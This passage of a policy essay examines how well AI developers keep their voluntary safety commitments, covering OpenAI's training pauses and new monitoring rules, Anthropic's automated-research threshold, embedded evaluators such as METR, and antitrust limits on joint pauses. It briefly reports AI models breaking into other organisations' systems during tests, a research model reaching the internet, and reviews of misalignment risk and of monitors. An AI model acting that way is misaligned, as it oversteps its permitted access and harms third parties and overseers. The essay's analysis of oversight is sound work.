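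OpenAI also introduced programs that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of an attack or an attempt to get around safeguards. Staff must stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company short of chips would be unlikely to use that much computing power just for publicity.

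On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had become the first to reach the Critical level and described the safeguards it would need. The order of events roughly follows the framework: early evidence, a pause, safeguards, then further work. But the halt rule is weaker than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that it considers adequate, and no one else has to agree.

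OpenAI paused a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause went beyond the halt rule, which depends on what a model can do, not on whether something has gone wrong. OpenAI has said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage.

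These pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept delays for safety. Apart from the hold on the largest run, each lasted only a couple of weeks, and OpenAI could presumably use some of that time for other research. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop regardless of its framework, because its models had just broken into another company's systems. A pause that didn't follow an embarrassing incident would be stronger evidence.

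### OpenAI rewrites its rules

The August events also led OpenAI to say that its framework had to change, SecurityWeek reports. The company said it would apply its alignment methods, which aim to make models behave as intended, at more stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes these changes as a plan to rewrite the whole rulebook.

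The new rules appeared in stages. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" because new abilities are hard to predict. In October, it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

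*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups these measures into three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

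These rules strengthen OpenAI's framework where it was weakest. The 2025 version focused on safeguards before release and required few precautions during training below the Critical level, but the incidents of 2026 happened during research. Some of the new rules are also specific enough for someone with access to test, unlike a promise of "robust" safeguards. For example, an inspector could time how long a halt order takes to carry out.

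It is too early to know whether the rules will last. OpenAI wrote them within months of several serious incidents, when its staff and the public were paying close attention. It is also harder to train a model to do research or use websites without internet access, so a competitor that keeps the connection may gain an advantage.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other threshold. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, the threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic chose the progress of AI.

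The two readings differ a good deal. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to that, because experiments also need time and chips. Anthropic called the change mostly a clarification, and it did resolve the ambiguity, but it did so by choosing the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

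On 8 July Anthropic again made the threshold harder to cross. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argued that the danger lies in self-reinforcing progress, and that steady progress need not become self-reinforcing. Its August Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic timed the revision to avoid that result.

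On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so the company can meet the threshold even if a single model does not.

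Anthropic had good commercial reasons to delay the admission. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the admission drew criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic could have stayed silent for months by reading "expect" more loosely. But it made the admission in a securities filing, where a company can face legal claims for misleading investors, so the law may have encouraged its candour.

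Anthropic's statement that it had crossed the threshold did not oblige it to stop. For this threshold, its policy lists ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models, and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. The policy it abandoned in February, before it reported the crossing, would have required it to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at its own Critical threshold for self-improvement, but sets that threshold much higher, at five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months.

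### Which promises are now law

California was the first US state to make safety frameworks mandatory. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be a violation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

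Because the law does not set the safeguards, a developer that finds its framework too strict can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February, provided it explains the change. It can't lawfully keep the framework and ignore it. On platforms, outsiders find that kind of reversal hardest to detect.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Its duties were due to begin on 1 January 2027 and include reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

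Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A code of practice describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework. Signing the code is optional, but developers must still meet the Act's requirements, even if they rewrite their own policies.

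OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework covers the legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to the risk of a single incident killing more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The voluntary Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law therefore covers many smaller disasters that the voluntary framework leaves out, but the promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting.

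In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In the US, whether a model is held back still depends mostly on the developer's willingness.

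## Who can check an AI developer's safety commitments

Anyone with an account can test whether a platform labels AI videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues did so by posting 17 files and waiting a day. Outsiders can't test in the same way whether OpenAI halts development when its framework requires it to, because the work takes place inside the company, often on models the public can't use.

### Four levels of checking

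| What a checker needs | A commitment of this kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A public document | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anyone |
| A released model | OpenAI, like the other White House signatories, will mark AI-generated images | Anyone who can use the model and a detector |
| Internal test results | Anthropic will apply extra measures if AI doubles the pace of its progress | Staff, and outsiders whom the company lets in |
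| A view of internal conduct over time | OpenAI staff will stop an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | People who are inside when it happens |

A reader can check the first commitment by looking at the report's publication date, but a report published on time may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges have the same limit because they are based only on public disclosures, which may also be wrong.

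The second kind is closest to an AI label, since a rival tester can repeat any check of a model's output. But this works only for models on the market and for qualities that show in their output.

For the third, a checker needs figures on how fast a company's models are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI. For the fourth, even a well-informed visitor would learn little in a day. An inspector would have to know about every serious alert over several months, including those staff dismissed, and what staff did about each.

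Some commitments have parts that different people can check. Anyone can read OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level. But only internal tests show whether a model has reached that level, and only someone inside the company can confirm that the work stopped.

### Testing by invitation

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for years. OpenAI says it has done so since GPT-4, in 2023. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its model o3. The testers received early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development, and candidates for the final release.

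The public learned little from METR's early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes this work as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it did not want people to think it had "audited" either model.

Tests shortly before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm while only the developer's own staff are using it, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Testing the finished product also reveals nothing about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and much of the risk depends on these procedures. A model may recognise that it is being tested.

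METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

A developer can also choose not to submit a model for outside review. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

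### METR moves into Anthropic

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent.

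The arrangement began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. The role Amodei described gives them a broad scope. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treats this as the main news. Anthropic must see a report before it can redact it, so some delay is unavoidable. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

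Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR is too small and many of its staff move in the same social circles as the people they assess. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objected to the comparison with banks, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

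METR criticised Anthropic publicly in its later reviews, which partly answers the objection about independence. It doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't ask that of its supervisor.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR had already reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports that spring. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

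The next review covered a different risk, that a model might work against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argued that this risk was low because the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, severe misalignment was unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

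That reason affects how long the conclusion will hold, because developers make their models more capable every few months. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers did this work under older, stricter terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's comments.

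METR had much more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR also read a private version of the August report for the companion review, in which it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

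*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that describing the speed-up as about two would have informed readers better.

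Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2," fairly represented its best estimate. But its threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the phrase could describe an estimate of 1.2 as well as 1.97. Readers needed to know how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have contributed to the announcement, alongside the company's legal reasons to be candid.

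### What a scorecard would have missed

Anthropic would have scored well on a public scorecard in August, because it had promised a Risk Report and published a long one that described its methods and listed their limitations. A reader could have challenged the report's argument, but could not have discovered that the private version expressed less certainty or that unpublished examples gave reason to doubt the monitoring.

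Even preparing for an evaluator can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and believed it had found every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across a batch the search had missed while they were collecting transcripts METR had requested. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

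The public still has to trust METR on most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another evaluator might have interpreted it differently.

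A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". By contrast, a sceptic can check AI labels by uploading the files again. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said when METR moved in that access is valuable, but so are expertise and tests that others can repeat.

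### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September and also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
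|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
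| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; one public report, covering released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and can reject someone over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. Transluce may request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

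The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these restrictions, because OpenAI's worst incident of the year involved a model it had not released. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the board committee, but not the public, would learn of it.

Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI employees are also subject to conditions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, including these. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

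Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging service where employees discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator who can't read those messages will mostly see what people chose to write up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

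Altman's promise is easy to check because the assessors published their terms. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, since the Accord commits companies to less.

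If these terms became permanent, OpenAI would have narrowed Altman's promise within about two months. But it has called the programme a pilot and plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so it is too early to call this a reversal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders have sometimes been the only source on how a developer behaves. The public heard that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o because someone told a newspaper. Employees can notice things that no evaluator thought to ask about, but they risk losing their jobs if they report them.

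On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

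The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what staff may pass on, and a researcher could break such a rule while trying to make an assessment more accurate. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge who is right.

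Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who doubts a safety test now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. The terms for Apollo, announced five weeks later, may protect such an employee by providing an approved way to talk, but they also let OpenAI know who is talking. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the assessors' conditions unacceptable.

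### Compared with Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest equivalent among platforms, since it also examines a company from outside with the company's consent.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Oversight Board at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | METR lives on donations; AI companies provide access and model use | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Meta, through an irrevocable trust |
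| Choice of subject | Broad role set out in Amodei's pledge | Scope agreed with OpenAI | The Board picks its cases |
| Access | Internal tools and documents | Selected models, tests and records | Meta's answers to the Board's questions |
| Power over the company | None | None, but Transluce can appeal to a board committee | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy |
| Duty to reply in public | None in Amodei's pledge | None in Transluce's terms | Within 60 days |

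Meta pays for the Board while METR relies on donors, so the evaluators' funding looks more independent. But the trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board by cutting its budget, whereas a developer could end an evaluator's work by withdrawing access. Goodfire's position is less clear than the other assessors'. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

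Evaluators can see more than the Board can. To learn how Meta had handled the fake Haifa video, the Board sent Meta questions and had to trust the answers. METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's internal writing, and found a difference. The Board has never been able to routinely make that kind of comparison with Meta's enforcement data. But the Board mostly judges posts that the public can see or that it can describe in full, so readers can dispute its reasoning in a way they can't when an evaluator's evidence is a redacted table.

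Unlike the evaluators, the Board can also overrule the company, though only on individual posts. METR can't delay a release or order another test. It can only publish its findings and hope that customers, investors or legislators take notice.

A duty to reply would be the Board's easiest feature to copy. Meta declined or put off several of the Board's recommendations after the Haifa case, but it had to do so in public, one by one, and that gave the Board a list to return to. Anthropic told the British committee that it "broadly" agreed with METR's November conclusions. A point-by-point answer with a deadline would also have shown where Anthropic disagreed and what it would change in its next Risk Report.

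## How far the platform record carries over to AI developers

An evaluator working inside an AI developer can learn whether the company is keeping a promise now, but not whether it will keep it once circumstances change. Platforms' promises have already been through a takeover, layoffs and several elections, so their record may help to predict what developers will do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

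1. Platforms made promises about synthetic media that nobody outside the company could enforce.
2. These promises weakened when the owner, the finances or the politics changed.
3. AI developers' promises are similar in the respects that mattered.
4. AI developers' promises are therefore likely to weaken under similar conditions.

### Testing the premises

Outsiders largely could not enforce the platforms' promises in the US. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation*, Elon Musk apparently broke X's policy when he shared the altered Harris video, and the federal government was still relying on platforms to regulate themselves. The DSA in Europe and SB 53 in California give legal force to some promises by platforms and developers, so the enforcement argument applies best to promises a company can change without breaking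 the law.

Some promises did weaken when conditions changed, but the evidence is selective. Nobody has counted all the promises that survived a new owner, an election or a similar change, so the record can't show how likely a promise is to weaken. TikTok's rules, for example, survived the threat of a US ban. Platforms also tightened their rules in 2026, after fake war footage and the Grok scandal. If developers behave like platforms, they would be expected to strengthen some promises after an accident, as OpenAI did after its models broke into other companies' systems.

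Like platforms, AI developers write and interpret their own promises, and Google and Meta are both platforms and developers. Developers have also already narrowed or withdrawn parts of their frameworks, so the evidence that their promises can weaken doesn't come only from the comparison with platforms. But the causes look different. Anthropic withdrew its central promise without a new owner or a round of cost-cutting, and said it did so because careless rivals would otherwise set the pace. Competition played a smaller part in the platforms' reversals, so their record is a better guide to whether developers' promises can weaken than to when they will.

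### Why developers might do better

Developers should have an easier task than platforms, because they mostly promise to control their own conduct, while platforms have to police billions of posts by other people. A developer can build a mark into every image its tool produces, whereas a platform has to recognise images from many companies' tools. But platforms also failed at tasks within their own control, such as reading intact provenance records. Some of the developers' promises also involve policing other people. When Anthropic screens conversations for requests about biological weapons, it will miss some of them and flag some harmless conversations, as moderators do with posts.

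Moderation also restricts speech, and the US parties disagree about it, so a company can please one of them by dropping a rule. A politician is unlikely to campaign for a model that helps people make nerve gas, so promises about weapons may be safer from political pressure than promises about misinformation. Promises to slow development are more exposed to that pressure, because a developer that wants the Trump administration's goodwill has a reason to promise less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

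The possible harms are also much larger. Managers who believe that a model could help kill thousands of people may accept delays that they would never accept for an AI label. But as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the catastrophic risks of AI fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A developer would therefore bear all the losses from a delay but only part of the losses from a disaster. Disasters of this size are also rare, and every year without one makes an expensive precaution look less necessary.

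Fear of liability or of an accident may partly make up for this. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, and a developer whose own model produced the harmful material has a weaker claim to that protection. Securities law may already have encouraged Anthropic to be candid about its research threshold. Accidents clearly prompted OpenAI to act, but its pauses in 2026 are weaker evidence of whether a developer will stop when the danger is only a forecast.

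Finally, some of the platforms' changes corrected bad rules. Meta replaced an incoherent deepfake ban with labels, and counting that only as a broken promise would make the record look worse than it is. Developers deserve the same allowance, since they wrote their first frameworks with little experience of the models they would have to cover. One way to tell a correction from a retreat is to check whether the new rule still serves the old one's purpose. Meta's labels partly did, because they still warned some viewers about fakes. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite does worse on this test, because more disclosure does not serve the purpose of a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

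### Why they might do worse

Breaches by AI developers are harder to see than breaches by platforms, so a developer that cuts a safety test short risks less embarrassment than a platform that leaves a deepfake unlabelled.

Developers also lose more than platforms do by waiting. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. A developer that stopped for four months while its rivals kept up that pace would fall one doubling behind, whereas a platform that spent four months repairing its labels would lose very little.

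The sums at stake also differ. A platform has to pay for reviewers and software to enforce its rule on synthetic media, and X saved money by cutting such staff. Keeping a promise to halt would require a developer to stop work on what Felstead calls its "most important and financially lucrative products".

These differences matter most for promises to stop or delay a model, which are costly to keep and hard for outsiders to check. The platform record may even overstate how well developers will keep those promises. Promises to mark images or publish reports cost much less to keep and are easier to check.

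### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Platforms and AI developers overlap so much that comparing them gives only narrow support for general claims about voluntary promises. The chemical industry is a more distant comparison. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, a description that many would now apply to AI.

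Responsible Care resembled a safety framework in several ways. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. No outside party had to verify the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

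To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that estimate.

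Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used stricter controls for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully advertise both its membership and its progress even though membership hadn't caused the progress.

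King and Lenox describe two ways a programme without penalties can fail. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and companies may do less once membership has eased the pressure on them (moral hazard). Poor performers do not seem to have rushed to join the AI pledges, since the first signatories of the White House commitments scored higher than the next group. Moral hazard is the more serious worry for AI, because outsiders can rarely see how much effort a signatory makes.

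The nuclear industry regulated itself more successfully. King and Lenox, reviewing earlier research, report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, was apparently very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which once ordered a plant to shut down after such a report. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and METR has no regulator to report to that could stop a training run in the US.

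King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate companies and impose penalties. Embedded evaluators are informed but can't impose penalties. AI also has no real equivalent of the law that produced the emissions data. That law covered members and non-members alike and let researchers compare them without asking permission.

Responsible Care later improved. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited this research with a direct role in the programme's reform. King also finds that effective programmes tend to have impartial compliance checks, backed by a threat from regulators or campaigners. Voluntary programmes can therefore recover from a weak start, provided someone can measure the weakness.

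### Promises that head off laws

A voluntary promise can also reduce demand for a law, and if the company later weakens the promise, the public may end up with neither. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested part of this idea experimentally in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation each group then wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had found the effect only when nearly all companies took part.

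Joint pledges by most of the leading developers, like those at the White House and in Seoul, should have this effect. But in two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce a change, support for laws requiring it can increase. People may take the announcement as a sign that the problem is real and the solution affordable.

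AI law is consistent with both findings. The EU, California and New York all passed laws after developers had made their pledges, so the pledges didn't prevent regulation there. Congress has not passed a comparable law on safety frameworks, but the pledges are only one of many possible reasons. The experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, which is only indirectly related to what a legislature does.

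### When rivals promise together

If competition makes it hard for one developer to hold back alone, the obvious remedy is for several to commit together. By June 2026, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead explains why Anthropic's lawyers might still advise against signing such an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, a test known as the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' motives. A joint pause, in which rivals would agree to stop developing and releasing products, is close to the standard example of an agreement to limit output.

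Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall on third parties, but a company would need years of litigation to find out.

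The legal risk grows as the commitment becomes more binding. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still delays another's product. A formal pact carries the most risk. A pause needs notification, verification and penalties to work, and each of these also helps to prove in court that an agreement exists.

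The question reached a court within three months. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a class action in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the subscribers want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

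The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describe the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman then said there was no need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

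The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Several chief executives can say that slower progress would be wise without committing to any particular pace, and OpenAI's weeks of joint work may have concerned safety methods. No ruling had been reported by early December. But the suit already bears on future promises, because developers now know that if they publicly offer to pause on the condition that their rivals do too, someone may cite the offer in court.

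The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their objection to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". OpenAI's two pauses would therefore be acceptable under their theory. This leaves developers in an awkward position, because antitrust law is least likely to prohibit promises a company makes alone, and Anthropic says competition makes such promises impossible to keep.

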